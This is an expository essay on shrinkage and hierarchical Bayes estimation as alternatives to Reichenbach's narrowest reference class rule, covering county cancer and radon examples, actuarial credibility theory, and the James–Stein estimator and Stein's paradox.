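# Shrinkage and hierarchical Bayes as an alternative to the narrowest reference class

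## The narrowest-class rule and the problem of small samples

Shrinkage is a method for estimating something about a small group by moving the group's own average part of the way toward the average of a larger group. Statisticians use it when a group's own records are informative but few. Hierarchical Bayes is a form of shrinkage in which the analyst treats the groups' true values as draws from a common distribution and also infers that distribution from the data. Both are alternatives to an older rule from the philosophy of probability, that of using the statistics of the most specific group to which a case belongs and ignoring the others.

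### One person, several frequencies

A reference class is a set of cases whose observed frequency or average one uses to estimate something about one member. In an invented example, an insurer wants to know the chance that a particular driver will make a claim next year. Last year, 5 per cent of all drivers in the country made a claim. This driver is under twenty-five, and 10 per cent of drivers under twenty-five claimed. She also owns a certain sports car, and the insurer has records of twelve drivers under twenty-five with that car, three of whom (25 per cent) claimed. She belongs to all three classes, each contained in the one before, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which percentage is her chance. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

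In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn traced the reference class problem to the fact that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Most later discussion starts from the answer given by the twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach. His example, which the blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces, is a man of forty who has tuberculosis. The probability of his death could be estimated from statistics on men of forty or on people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach thought it obvious that one should use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics".

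Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, describes a version of this advice as widely held for direct inference, the step from a known frequency in a class to a probability for one of its members. In this version, the frequency should come from the most specific class for which one can make a warranted and fairly precise judgment of it. Reichenbach's two classes overlap, but neither contains the other, so the advice does not settle which to use if nobody has figures for men of forty with tuberculosis. The advice is easier to apply to nested classes, like the insurer's, where it becomes what we may call the narrowest-class rule: the estimate depends only on the most specific class with usable statistics.

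Most of the difficulty is in the word "reliable". If Venn was right, one can always narrow the class by adding another property, until it holds one person and no record. Only Reichenbach's requirement that the statistics be reliable stops the narrowing, and the rule sets no standard for reliability. *On the Reference Class Problem* takes reliable statistics to imply a detailed knowledge of causes. A statistician would probably ask first how many cases there are. The insurer has twelve, and whether the estimate for the driver is 25 per cent or 10 per cent depends entirely on whether twelve is enough.

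### What a broad class leaves out

The case for the rule is strong. A doctor who used the death rate of all men of forty to estimate the tubercular man's chance of dying would be ignoring the most important thing she knew about him.

The frequency in a broad class is a weighted average of the frequencies in its parts, so it can be wrong for every member. Suppose half of a population has a 2 per cent risk of some disease and the other half has an 18 per cent risk. The overall rate is 10 per cent, which is wrong by eight percentage points for everyone. Counting more people would make the estimate of the overall rate more precise but would not reduce this error. If the true rate in each half were known, using it would be at least as accurate on average as using the overall rate. The two would be equally accurate only if both halves had the same rate.

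With unlimited data, the narrowest-class rule gives the right answer, and so does shrinkage, because it barely changes the average of a class with many observations. The two approaches give different answers when the narrow class has few observations.

### County kidney cancer rates

The standard illustration uses kidney cancer deaths in U.S. counties. It appears in the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* by Andrew Gelman and colleagues, and *Kidney cancer example*, a set of teaching notes, credits it to a 1998 article by Gelman. A county's raw rate is its number of deaths divided by its population.

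*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) maps the tenth of US counties with the lowest kidney cancer rates and the tenth with the highest. Both groups tend to be very rural and lie mostly in the Midwest, the South and the West, and many of the high-rate counties border low-rate ones. One could easily attribute the low rates to clean air, clean water and fresh food, and the high rates to poverty and poor access to doctors.

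The counties on both lists have small populations. The standard error of an average, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one, equals σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of individual cases and n is the number of cases. Wainer credits this formula to the eighteenth-century mathematician Abraham de Moivre. Chance therefore moves a county's rate about ten times as far as it moves the rate of a county with a hundred times the population. In Wainer's plot of age-adjusted rates against population, the rates in small counties range from 0 to 20 per 100,000, while those in the largest counties are all about 5.

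Ryder, in *Reproducing the kidney cancer example from BDA*, reworks the textbook analysis with deaths from the 1980s. A typical county has about one death per 10,000 inhabitants over the period. A county of 1,000 people will probably have no deaths, which puts it in the lowest tenth, but a single death gives it a rate ten times the average and puts it in the highest tenth. If every county had the same underlying risk, the expected number of deaths in a county of that size would be 0.1. Under a Poisson distribution, about nine in ten such counties would then record no deaths and the rest at least one, so chance alone would produce both of Wainer's maps. In a county of a million, the expected number would be about 100, give or take 10. Ryder warns that he is no expert on cancer rates and that his data lack adjustments that the textbook made without describing them, so his rates should not be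 compared with Wainer's, but the argument about small counties does not depend on those rates.

None of this rules out real differences between counties or an effect of rural life. But if a county of 1,000 people counts as a class with usable statistics, the narrowest-class rule produces two estimates that nobody would believe: ten times the national risk for a resident of a county with one death, and no risk for a resident of the next county, which had no deaths.

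Mistakes of this kind can be expensive. Wainer describes the movement to break up large American schools, which the Gates Foundation began to support in the late 1990s. By 2001 the foundation had given about $1.7 billion to education projects of all kinds. Part of the evidence for smaller schools was that they were unusually common among the best performers. Wainer and Harris Zwerling looked at fifth-grade reading scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The 50 smallest schools, about 3 per cent of the total, included six of the 50 best, four times as many as one would expect if size made no difference, but they also included nine of the 50 worst.

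The CDC, the US federal health agency, urges caution with cancer rates for a single year, especially when they rest on few cases. The New Mexico Department of Health sets a cut-off in its table of kidney cancer by county. It flags any figure whose relative standard error (the standard error as a share of the estimate) exceeds 50 per cent, tells readers not to use such a figure for decisions, and suggests combining years, areas or age groups instead. This is close to Reichenbach's rule with a standard of reliability added. For a simple count of rare events, the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the count, so the cut-off flags counties with fewer than about four cases.

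### Bias, variance and mean squared error

To say exactly what goes wrong in small counties, statisticians split the error of an estimate into two parts. Imagine collecting the data many times over under the same conditions and computing the estimate each time. The bias is the difference between the average of these estimates and the truth. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The mean squared error is the average squared distance of the estimates from the truth, and it obeys a simple identity:

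mean squared error = variance + bias²

The identity follows from writing each error as the estimate minus the average estimate, plus the average estimate minus the truth. Squaring this sum gives the two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because the estimates' deviations above and below their average cancel out.

The narrow class's own rate is unbiased but may have a large variance, while the broad class's rate has almost no variance but is biased by however much the narrow class differs from it. Suppose a county's true rate is 1.5 deaths per 10,000, which is 50% above the national rate of 1. If the county has 1,000 inhabitants, its own rate typically misses the truth by about 3.9 per 10,000, while the national rate misses it by 0.5. The squared error of the county's own rate is therefore about sixty times larger. The two errors are equal at a population of 60,000, and above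 that the county's own rate is more accurate.

### Three ways to pool

An analyst with many narrow classes can estimate each class from its own data alone (no pooling), give all the classes one common estimate (complete pooling), or blend the two estimates (partial pooling). Shrinkage is partial pooling done to lower the expected error.

Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, use a survey of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, covering 5,677 homes in the mid-Atlantic states. Three of the region's 277 counties had no measurements, and the rest had between 1 and 261. On a logarithmic scale, radon levels within a county varied with a standard deviation of about 1.0, and the true county averages varied around the regional average with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Gelman and Price point out that giving the counties a common distribution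 does not make them identical. Complete pooling would be correct only if the standard deviation between counties were zero.

These two numbers determine the mean squared error of each approach, averaged over counties and taking the regional average as known. A county's own average has an error of 1.0²/n, where n is the number of homes measured there. The regional average has an error of 0.7², or 0.49, whatever n is. The simplest blend is the midpoint of the two averages. The sampling error in a county's average is uncorrelated with the county's true deviation from the regional average, so the midpoint's mean squared error is a quarter of the sum of the other two.

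| Homes measured | No pooling (county's own average) | Complete pooling (regional average) | Midpoint of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 261 | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With a sample of two homes, the county's average and the regional average have about the same error, and the midpoint between them has half as much. With 25 homes, the midpoint has three times the error of the county's own average. A fixed blend therefore doesn't work as a general policy, and the weight on the county's average has to rise as its sample grows.

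Partial pooling gives a better estimate for each county on average, but it introduces its own distortion when the counties are ranked. In Ryder's reworking, the highest and lowest tenths after shrinkage consist mostly of populous counties, and he regards these as the places where there is reason to believe that the rate really is high or low. That seems right about the counties on the list, but a list of the highest shrunken estimates will tend to miss small counties whose true levels are high. Gelman and Price prove that shrinkage produces a distortion opposite to the one in the raw rates, even when the statistical model is correct. In the radon data, counties with fewer than about six measurements are far too likely to appear in the top tenth by raw average, and far too unlikely to appear there after shrinkage. Surveyors had sampled much of West Virginia thinly, so a map of shrunken estimates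 would make it look uniform even if its counties varied a great deal.

### The target and the evidence

The narrowest-class rule conflates a claim about what to estimate with a claim about what evidence to use. The first is that, for a resident of a small county, the thing to estimate is the true rate in that county, not the national rate. The second is that only the county's own deaths may count toward the estimate. A statistician who uses shrinkage accepts the first claim and rejects the second. The statistician uses the national rate because it is informative about the county, just as other patients' records are informative about a new patient. Thorn's formulation seems to allow this, since a warranted and fairly precise judgment of a county's rate need not come from the county's own tally alone.

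A defender of the stricter rule can reply that deaths elsewhere are not facts about this county, and that using them assumes a resemblance nobody has checked. Gelman and Price's model does assume a resemblance, because it draws every county's true value from one distribution. It also assumes that the amount of data from a county is unrelated to its true value. This second assumption fails in one of Wainer's school examples. Among Pennsylvania's eleventh-graders, students at bigger schools did better overall, which he attributes to a broader curriculum and more specialised teachers. Moving a small high school's score toward the average of all schools would therefore tend to make it too high.

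The narrowest-class rule also assumes that counties resemble one another, and in some cases it assumes this more strongly than shrinkage does. When a county's record falls below the standard of reliability, a follower of the rule moves up to the state or the nation and treats the county as if it were exactly average. Under a cut-off like New Mexico's, a county's own record is ignored if it has three cases but relied on entirely if it has four. Shrinkage relies steadily less on the resemblance between counties as the county's own record grows.

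## How reliability sets the weight

Shrinkage needs a formula that reduces the weight on the broad class as a county's record grows. The standard formula comes from a model in which cases differ within each class and the classes' true values differ from one another.

### The two-level normal model

Take a collection of narrow classes, such as counties, inside one broad class. Class j has a true value θ_j that nobody observes. The model treats θ_j as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ²:

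θ_j ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the broad value, and τ², the between-class variance, measures how much the true values of the classes differ. Individual cases scatter around θ_j with variance σ², so the average x̄_j of n independent cases has variance σ²/n:

x̄_j ~ N(θ_j, σ²/n), given θ_j

By Bayes' theorem, the probability density of θ_j after seeing the data (the posterior) is proportional to its density before the data times the density of the observed average given θ_j. Both factors are normal, so the logarithm of their product is, apart from a constant,

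−½ [ (θ_j − μ)²/τ² + (x̄_j − θ_j)²/(σ²/n) ]

The sum of two quadratics is a quadratic. The posterior is therefore normal too, and its mean lies at its peak, where the derivative is zero:

(x̄_j − θ_j)/(σ²/n) = (θ_j − μ)/τ²

Solving for θ_j gives the estimate:

posterior mean = w·x̄_j + (1 − w)·μ

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) = n/(n + σ²/τ²)

*Hierarchical Gaussian Models*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, derives the same result and describes it as a precision-weighted average, where precision is one divided by the variance. The class's own average has a variance of σ²/n around the true value. The broad value has an expected squared error of τ² as an estimate for a single class. Their weights are proportional to the inverses of these errors, n/σ² and 1/τ².

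This gives "reliable" in Reichenbach's advice a definite meaning. A broad class gets more weight when its parts resemble one another, and its size matters only if it is too small to estimate μ precisely.

The ratio σ²/τ² is also the number of cases at which the two estimates get equal weight. In the radon survey that Gelman and Price used, σ was about 1.0 and τ about 0.7, so the ratio is about 2. If a county has two measured homes, their average gets a weight of about one half, and a county with none gets the regional average.

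### The two limits

The weight w approaches 1 as n grows without limit, because the other classes then add nothing to the class's own record. It also approaches 1 as τ² grows without limit, because the classes then differ so much that the others carry no information about this one. The narrowest-class rule is the limit w = 1, and complete pooling is the limit w = 0. Complete pooling is right if τ² is zero and unavoidable if the class has no data.

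*Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models*, lecture notes from the University of Toronto, treats both extremes as special cases of one model, with the standard deviation between classes forced to infinity or zero. In this model, taking a rate from four cases at face value means assuming that τ² is very large compared with σ²/4, even though it may seem to require no assumption about other classes.

Analysts sometimes choose between the two limits with a classical statistical test instead of a reliability cut-off. They compare the variation between classes with the variation within them, then use separate averages if the classes differ by a statistically significant amount and the common average if they don't. This is better than a cut-off on sample size alone because it tests whether the classes differ. But it still gives every class one of the two extreme weights, even when the result is close to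 the significance threshold.

### The expected error of a blend

Suppose an analyst puts some weight b on the class's average, not necessarily the best one. The error of the blend is b times the sampling error plus (1 − b) times the gap between μ and the true value. These two parts are uncorrelated, so

expected squared error = b²·σ²/n + (1 − b)²·τ²

Let σ²/n = 4 and τ² = 1. The narrow estimate (b = 1) has an expected squared error of 4, and the broad one (b = 0) has an error of 1. The formula for w gives the narrow estimate a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The blend's error is then 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8, which is 20% lower than the broad estimate's.

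The weight doesn't have to be exact. Moving b away from w adds (σ²/n + τ²)(b − w)² to the error, which in this example is 5(b − 0.2)². A weight of 0.1 or 0.3 gives an error of 0.85, and any weight between 0 and 0.4 beats the broad value alone. But a weight of 0.5 gives an error of 1.25, so an analyst who split the difference would do better to ignore the class's own data.

With the best weight at each sample size, the radon counties come out as follows.

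| Homes measured | Weight w on the county's own average | Error of the blend | Error of the better single estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| 261 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The gain is largest where the two estimates are about equally reliable, and it almost disappears once one is much better than the other.

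These errors are averages over classes, and blending can increase the error for an unusual class. In the example with σ²/n = 4 and τ² = 1, if a class's true value lies three units from μ, its blended estimate has an expected squared error of 0.16 + 0.64 × 9, or about 5.9, compared with 4 for its own average. The blend has the smaller error for classes within about 2.4 units of μ, which under the normal model is about 69 of every 70 classes.

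These calculations also assume that the analyst knows μ and τ². Usually both have to be estimated from data, which adds error.

### Proportions as earlier observations

The usual prior distribution for a proportion, such as a success rate, is the Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. It acts like a set of earlier observations added to the new ones.

Suppose the broad rate is 30 per cent and counts as 20 observations, or 6 successes and 14 failures. If a narrow class has 3 successes in 4 trials, the estimate is (6 + 3)/(20 + 4), or 37.5 per cent. If it has 300 successes in 400 trials, the estimate is 306/420, or about 73 per cent. The raw rate of the narrow class is 75 per cent both times, but its weight under the earlier formula, n/(n + k) with k = 20, is 4/24 in the first case and 400/420 in the second.

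The 20 observations are not the number of cases from which somebody calculated the 30 per cent. They express how closely the true rates of narrow classes cluster around it. Mayerson (1964), in *A Bayesian View of Credibility*, gives the conversion for a prior with mean m and variance τ²:

k = (m(1 − m) − τ²)/τ²

The numerator is the variance of a single yes-or-no case, averaged over the classes, so k is again σ²/τ². With m = 0.3, a k of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation between classes of ten percentage points. Mayerson's example is an accident frequency of 10 per cent. If the actuary's standard deviation for it is half a percentage point, the prior carries as much weight as about 3,600 observations, compared with about 220 if it is two points.

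The insurer has twelve young sports-car drivers, three of whom claimed. Whether twelve cases are enough depends partly on how much true claim rates vary between car models, which the insurer hasn't yet specified. The rate for all drivers under twenty-five was 10 per cent. If the models' true rates vary around it with a standard deviation of two points, the twelve drivers get a weight of 0.05 and the estimate is about 11 per cent. With a standard deviation of five points, the estimate is about 14 per cent, and with ten points it is about 19 per cent.

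For counts of rare events, Mayerson pairs the Poisson distribution with a Gamma prior, and k becomes m/τ². Suppose the national kidney cancer rate is 1 death per 10,000 people and true county rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 per 10,000. Then k is 40,000 people, and the prior is equivalent to a record of four deaths among that many people. For a county of 1,000, the estimate is 1.22 per 10,000 with one death and 0.98 with none, compared with raw rates of 10 and 0.

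### Counting each case once

In the model, the narrow class's cases don't enter the blend twice, through both x̄_j and μ, even though the class lies inside the broad one. The broad value μ is the centre of a distribution of true values, not a tally of records. If the analyst knows μ from elsewhere, the class's cases enter only through x̄_j.

In practice the broad figure is often a tally that includes the narrow class's own cases. This overlap hardly matters for a county of 1,000 people in a country of hundreds of millions, but it matters if the narrow class supplies half of the broad class's cases. The simplest remedy is to calculate the broad figure from the other classes alone. In *The Complement of Credibility*, Boor (1996) compares the broad values that actuaries use, makes statistical independence one of six criteria for a good one, and remarks that the actuarial literature had not previously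 covered it.

An analyst may also estimate μ from all the classes, including class j. The correct blend is then w·x̄_j + (1 − w)·μ̂, where μ̂ is the estimate of μ and w is unchanged. With eight equally well-measured classes, σ²/n = 4 and τ² = 1, x̄_j gets a weight of 0.2 directly and 0.8/8 = 0.1 through μ̂, for a total of 0.3. Estimating μ from the other seven classes gives the same total if the analyst raises the weight on x̄_j to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate.

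It is a mistake to mix the two methods by keeping class j in μ̂ and also raising its weight. A formula near the end of *Hierarchical Gaussian Models* does this, although the simulated results in the same notes use the correct weights. In the example with eight classes, that formula would give x̄_j a share of about 0.38.

### Credibility theory

Actuaries worked out the same weight for insurance premiums, largely on their own. They call it credibility.

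Whitney (1918), in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, reports on the work of an American committee on workers' compensation insurance. An employer who runs a machine shop would normally pay the average rate for machine shops, but the shop also has its own accident record. Whitney describes the problem as balancing the experience of the class against that of the individual risk. He observes that the problem hardly arises in fire insurance, because fires are so rare that one building's record is weak evidence.

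Whitney assumed that the true hazards of the shops in a class follow a normal distribution around the class average. If P is the accident rate of the class, and the class has ample data, his weight on the shop's own record reduces to

n/(n + P(1 − P)/τ²)

Since P(1 − P) is the variance of a single yes-or-no case, this equals n/(n + σ²/τ²). He compares the adjusted rate to a centre of gravity, the point where a line would balance if the two rates were weighted points on it.

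The committee could not measure τ² separately for every trade, so in practice it replaced the formula with Pn/(Pn + K), where Pn is the expected number of accidents and K is a constant chosen by judgment. A constant K implies that the spread of hazards within a trade is roughly proportional to the trade's average hazard. Whitney admitted that this did not fit over the whole range. To address this, the committee rated deaths and permanent total disabilities separately from all other losses, with a different K for each group.

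Bühlmann, in *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), showed that the formula does not require a normal distribution or any other particular distribution. He chose the constants a and b to minimise the expected squared error of a + b·x̄ as an estimate of an individual risk's true mean. The best a is (1 − b) times the portfolio average, which leaves the error expression from the previous pages, b²·σ²/n + (1 − b)²·τ². Minimising this gives b = n/(n + k), where k = σ²/τ² is the average variance within risks divided by the variance between their true means.

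This result is more general than the normal derivation but somewhat weaker, because it gives only the best estimate among linear functions of the average. For normal data, and for the Beta and Gamma priors with their matching distributions, the best linear estimate is also the best estimate of any kind. For other data, a nonlinear formula may do better. In a 1966 colloquium paper also called *Experience Rating and Credibility*, Bühlmann conjectured that averaging the logarithms of claim sizes might work better than averaging the sizes themselves.

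The σ²/n term in the formula also relies on the cases being independent. If an icy winter causes accidents across a district, a thousand drivers there provide less information than a thousand independent cases would. Bühlmann noted that one can then replace σ²/n with whatever function of n describes the actual sampling error.

He thought squared error alone was not enough to justify the estimate, so he added a second justification, which he credited to Paul Thyrion. If all risks with the same observed record are grouped together, and each group's premiums must equal its expected claims, then the premium for each risk must be the posterior mean. If the insurer charged every car model with three claims among twelve drivers a premium based on a 25 per cent claim rate, the group would overpay, because many of those models would have had a bad year by chance.

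American actuaries also had a version of the narrowest-class rule, which Mayerson calls full credibility. The actuary chooses a tolerance for chance error and works out how many claims a class needs to stay within it. For example, a 90 per cent chance of being within 5 per cent of the expected number requires about 1,080 claims. If a class has at least that many, the actuary rates it only on its own record.

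This standard is precise, but it depends only on σ²/n, not on τ². At a claim frequency of 10 per cent, 1,080 claims correspond to about 10,800 drivers. If the prior is worth 220 observations, their record should get a weight of 0.98, and full credibility is a harmless approximation. If the prior is worth 3,600, the weight is only 0.75. Mayerson therefore considers it sensible to ask which priors a body of data overwhelms, since no amount of data overwhelms all of them.

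The weight thus depends on the size of k, and for a long time actuaries had no general method of finding k. Whitney's committee set it by judgment. Almost fifty years later, Bühlmann wrote that it would be of great interest to estimate the two variances directly from observations, and that nobody had yet worked on the problem.

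## Stein's paradox: why separate estimates can be improved together

The formulas of Whitney and Bühlmann lower the error on average over a distribution of true values, and the analyst has to supply that distribution, or at least its variance. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved that, with three or more classes, some estimator always has a lower expected total error than estimating each class from its own data alone. His proof assumes nothing about how the true values are distributed, so an analyst who distrusts such assumptions can still improve on separate estimates.

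### The theorem

Suppose someone measures p quantities once each. Each measurement X_i is normally distributed around a fixed, unknown true value θ_i with variance 1, and the errors are independent. Class averages fit this description once the analyst divides each by its standard error. The obvious estimate of θ_i is X_i. Its expected squared error is 1, so the expected total squared error for the list X is p.

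One estimator dominates another if its expected error is never higher, whatever the true values are, and is lower for at least some of them. An estimator is admissible if no other estimator dominates it. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that the usual estimator X is admissible if p is 1 or 2 and inadmissible if p is 3 or more. He had been convinced that it must be admissible, and he thanked J. Tukey and H. Robbins for helping to change his mind.

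Stein's first estimator contained two constants whose size he left open. Five years later James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula:

θ̂ = (1 − (p − 2)/‖X‖²)·X

Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. This estimator's expected total squared error is below p for every possible set of true values. Efron (1978), in *Controversies in the Foundations of Statistics*, works through two cases with ten quantities. The formula multiplies every measurement by 0.33 if the squares sum to 12 and by 0.99 if they sum to 800.

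The analyst can shrink the measurements toward any list of targets chosen in advance, not only toward zero, by subtracting the targets, applying the formula and adding the targets back. In the terms of the previous section, each measurement gets the weight 1 − (p − 2)/‖X‖², where X is the list of differences between measurements and targets, and its target gets the remaining weight. The other measurements affect an estimate only through this weight.

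### Why it works

Each measurement is unbiased, but the list as a whole tends to lie farther from the target than the true values do. The expected value of ‖X‖² is ‖θ‖² + p, because each measurement error adds 1 to the sum on average. Efron calculates that with ten quantities and ‖θ‖² = 12, the measurements lie farther from zero than the true values about 90 per cent of the time. The probability is above one half for every θ and every target.

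To prove the theorem, write the estimator as X + g, where g = −(p − 2)X/‖X‖² is the step toward zero. The expected total squared error is then

p + E‖g‖² + 2 Σ E[g_i (X_i − θ_i)]

The sum on the right is negative if the steps tend to cancel the measurement errors. It contains the unknown true values, but a result known as Stein's identity removes them:

E[g_i (X_i − θ_i)] = E[∂g_i/∂X_i]

This follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the normal density at x is −(x − θ_i) times the density. Averaging the product of g_i and the error therefore gives the same result as averaging the derivative of g_i.

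The derivative of X_i/‖X‖² with respect to X_i is 1/‖X‖² − 2X_i²/‖X‖⁴, and adding this up over all p quantities gives (p − 2)/‖X‖². The last term of the error is therefore −2(p − 2)²E[1/‖X‖²]. The middle term, E‖g‖², is (p − 2)²E[1/‖X‖²]. Together they give

expected total squared error = p − (p − 2)²·E[1/‖X‖²]

The subtracted quantity is positive for every θ, which proves the theorem. If all the true values are zero, E[1/‖X‖²] equals 1/(p − 2), so the expected total squared error is 2 however many quantities there are. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives this short proof. James and Stein reached the same result by a longer calculation.

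They also split the error into two parts, one along the line from the target through X and one at right angles to it. Moving X along the line can't change the part at right angles, so all the gain comes from the error along the line. The formula reduces the expected square of that error to at most 2.

The size of the gain depends on how far the true values lie from the target. For ten quantities, the formula gives these totals.

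| Typical distance of a true value from its target, in standard errors | Error of X | Error of James–Stein | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 1 | 10 | 6.2 | 38% |
| 2 | 10 | 8.6 | 14% |
| 3 | 10 | 9.3 | 7% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.94 | 0.6% |

The guarantee holds for any target, but with a bad one it is worth almost nothing.

### Why two quantities are not enough

If p − 2 in the formula is replaced with another constant c, the same steps give an expected total squared error of p − (2c(p − 2) − c²)·E[1/‖X‖²], which is below p when c is between 0 and 2(p − 2). *Explaining the Stein Paradox* (Yung, 1999) gives this range and notes that c = p − 2 is the best choice. The range is empty when p is 2. E[1/‖X‖²] is also infinite when p is 1 or 2, because X falls close to zero often enough for the very large values of 1/‖X‖² there to make the average diverge.

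This rules out only one family of estimators. Stein ruled out all the others for p = 2. He first showed that if anything dominates X, then so does some estimator that treats all directions alike. The bias of such an estimator points straight toward or away from the target, so its length can be written as ψ/‖θ‖, where ψ is positive for a pull toward the target and may change with t = ‖θ‖². Stein's argument gives a lower limit for the expected total error, which after some rearranging is

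p + ψ²/t − 2(p − 2)ψ/t − 4ψ′

The term ψ²/t is the error added by the bias, and the two terms after it come from the variance. With three or more quantities, setting ψ to the constant p − 2 gives a net reduction in error of (p − 2)²/t. Stein showed that no estimator can improve on this rate everywhere far from the target.

With two quantities, the term containing p − 2 vanishes, so the error can stay at or below 2 only if ψ′ is at least ψ²/(4t). If ψ is positive anywhere, growth this fast makes it infinite at a finite distance from the target, which is impossible. A negative ψ fails similarly as t decreases toward zero. So ψ must be zero everywhere, and the error can't fall below 2.

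### Two practical versions

When ‖X‖² is less than p − 2, the multiplier in the James–Stein formula is negative and every estimate changes sign. If there are ten quantities and their true values are all zero, this happens about 37 per cent of the time. The positive-part version sets the multiplier to zero in these cases, so the estimates stop at the target. It dominates the original formula, so James and Stein's estimator is inadmissible. Statisticians have since found admissible estimators that dominate X for five or more quantities, but the simple formulas remain in use because they are easy to compute and nearly as accurate.

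Usually nobody has a target ready in advance, and the natural choice is the average of the measurements themselves. The formula becomes

θ̂_i = X̄ + (1 − (p − 3)/S)(X_i − X̄)

where S is the sum of squared deviations from X̄. Once the average has been subtracted, the deviations have only p − 1 independent dimensions, so (p − 1) − 2 takes the place of p − 2. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* states the theorem in this form, for four or more quantities. If all the true values are equal, the expected total error is 3, of which 1 comes from estimating the common value. The gain now depends on how close the true values are to one another, which makes this version the natural one for narrow classes inside a broad class.

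Shrinkage can be understood through regression. Suppose we knew the true values and plotted each one against its measurement. The best line for predicting true values from measurements would usually be flatter than the line θ = X, and shrinkage estimators are attempts to estimate that flatter line. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* (Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, 2017) uses this plot to explain why two quantities are too few. A line through two points fits both exactly, so there is nothing to gain. By that reasoning three quantities should be enough, since three points already leave room for a flatter line, but shrinkage toward the average needs four. The explanation leaves out the error added by estimating the slope from the measurements.

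### What is surprising about it

Any fixed blend of the measurements and the target helps when the true values lie near the target. For example, halving every measurement gives an expected total squared error of p/4 + ‖θ‖²/4, which is well below p when the true values are small but grows without limit as they move away from zero. The James–Stein estimator never has a higher expected total squared error than X, however poor the target is. It avoids large losses because ‖X‖² tends to be large when the target is far from the true values, and this pushes the weight on the measurements toward 1.

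The quantities can also be unrelated. Combining the average height of Norwegians, the share of foreign cars in Chicago and the mass of a star, each divided by its standard error, would still reduce the expected total squared error. The car sample contains no information about Norwegian heights, but the three measurements together show roughly how far the whole list lies from the target, and the formula uses only that.

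It is hard to think of anyone who would care about the total error of estimates about Norwegians, cars and a star. The total adds squared errors in height to squared errors in car shares, weighted according to their standard errors. By contrast, a health agency that publishes rates for three thousand counties has an obvious interest in its total error.

Vassend and colleagues point out that shrinkage estimates can depend on how a quantity is described. Suppose 40 per cent of the cars in a Chicago sample are foreign, and an analyst shrinks this figure and 18 baseball batting averages toward their overall mean of about 27 per cent. The estimate for foreign cars falls below 40 per cent. If the analyst had recorded the share of domestic cars instead, that estimate would have fallen below 60 per cent. The two estimates contradict each other because the shares must add up to 100 per cent, yet each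 procedure lowers the expected total error in its own version of the problem. Some statisticians prefer the raw measurements because they don't depend on the description in this way.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumptions that make the proof short. James and Stein extended it to variances that have to be estimated, to non-normal errors, and to some measures of loss that level off for large errors. The choice of loss still matters, and Stein noted that someone who wants to minimise the largest single error may gain little or nothing.

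### How one quantity can lose

The guarantee covers only the total squared error, so individual estimates can get worse. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten quantities, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Across a thousand runs, shrinkage toward zero reduced the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. It improved the estimates of the first nine quantities, but the average squared error for the tenth rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

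Shrinkage can greatly increase the error for a single unusual quantity. Stein considered a large number p of quantities whose true values are all zero except one, which is √p. The best multiplier is then about one half. This cuts the total expected squared error from p to about p/2, but about half of the remaining error falls on the exceptional quantity. With a hundred quantities, its expected squared error would be about 25, compared with 1 for the raw measurement. Stein thought that concentrating the error in this way might be intolerable for some purposes, and he recommended splitting very large collections into groups and shrinking each group separately.

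Another remedy is to limit how far any estimate may move. Under the limited-translation rule, the analyst uses the James–Stein estimate if it is within, say, one standard error of the measurement, and otherwise moves the measurement one standard error toward it. According to the same chapter, this limit loses only about 10 per cent of the James–Stein gain in a well-known set of batting averages. The rule protects unusual cases even when no one knows in advance which they are.

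### Choosing the target after seeing the data

In *Reversing the Stein Effect*, Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012) use a *Star Trek* story to describe a way of choosing the target that turns the gain into a loss. The starship Enterprise has travelled at random through space and stopped at a known position X, which is normally distributed around the unknown position θ of a space station. The crew want to send a probe closer to the station. Because positions have three coordinates, an officer proposes James–Stein shrinkage. Any target will do, so the four hundred crew members suggest their home planets, which turn out to lie symmetrically around the ship. The officers consider picking one at random.

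The expression used in the proof shows what goes wrong. Take the variance as 1 and let T be the target, so that the step from X toward T has an average squared length of (p − 2)²·E[1/‖X − T‖²]. When T is fixed in advance, the step tends to cancel the measurement error, and this reduces the total by twice that amount. When T lies symmetrically around X, steps in opposite directions are equally likely and nothing cancels on average. The expected total is then

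p + (p − 2)²·E[1/‖X − T‖²]

The formula for a fixed target is the same except for a minus sign. The two results don't contradict each other, because the theorem requires the target to be independent of the measurements, and a target scattered around X depends on them.

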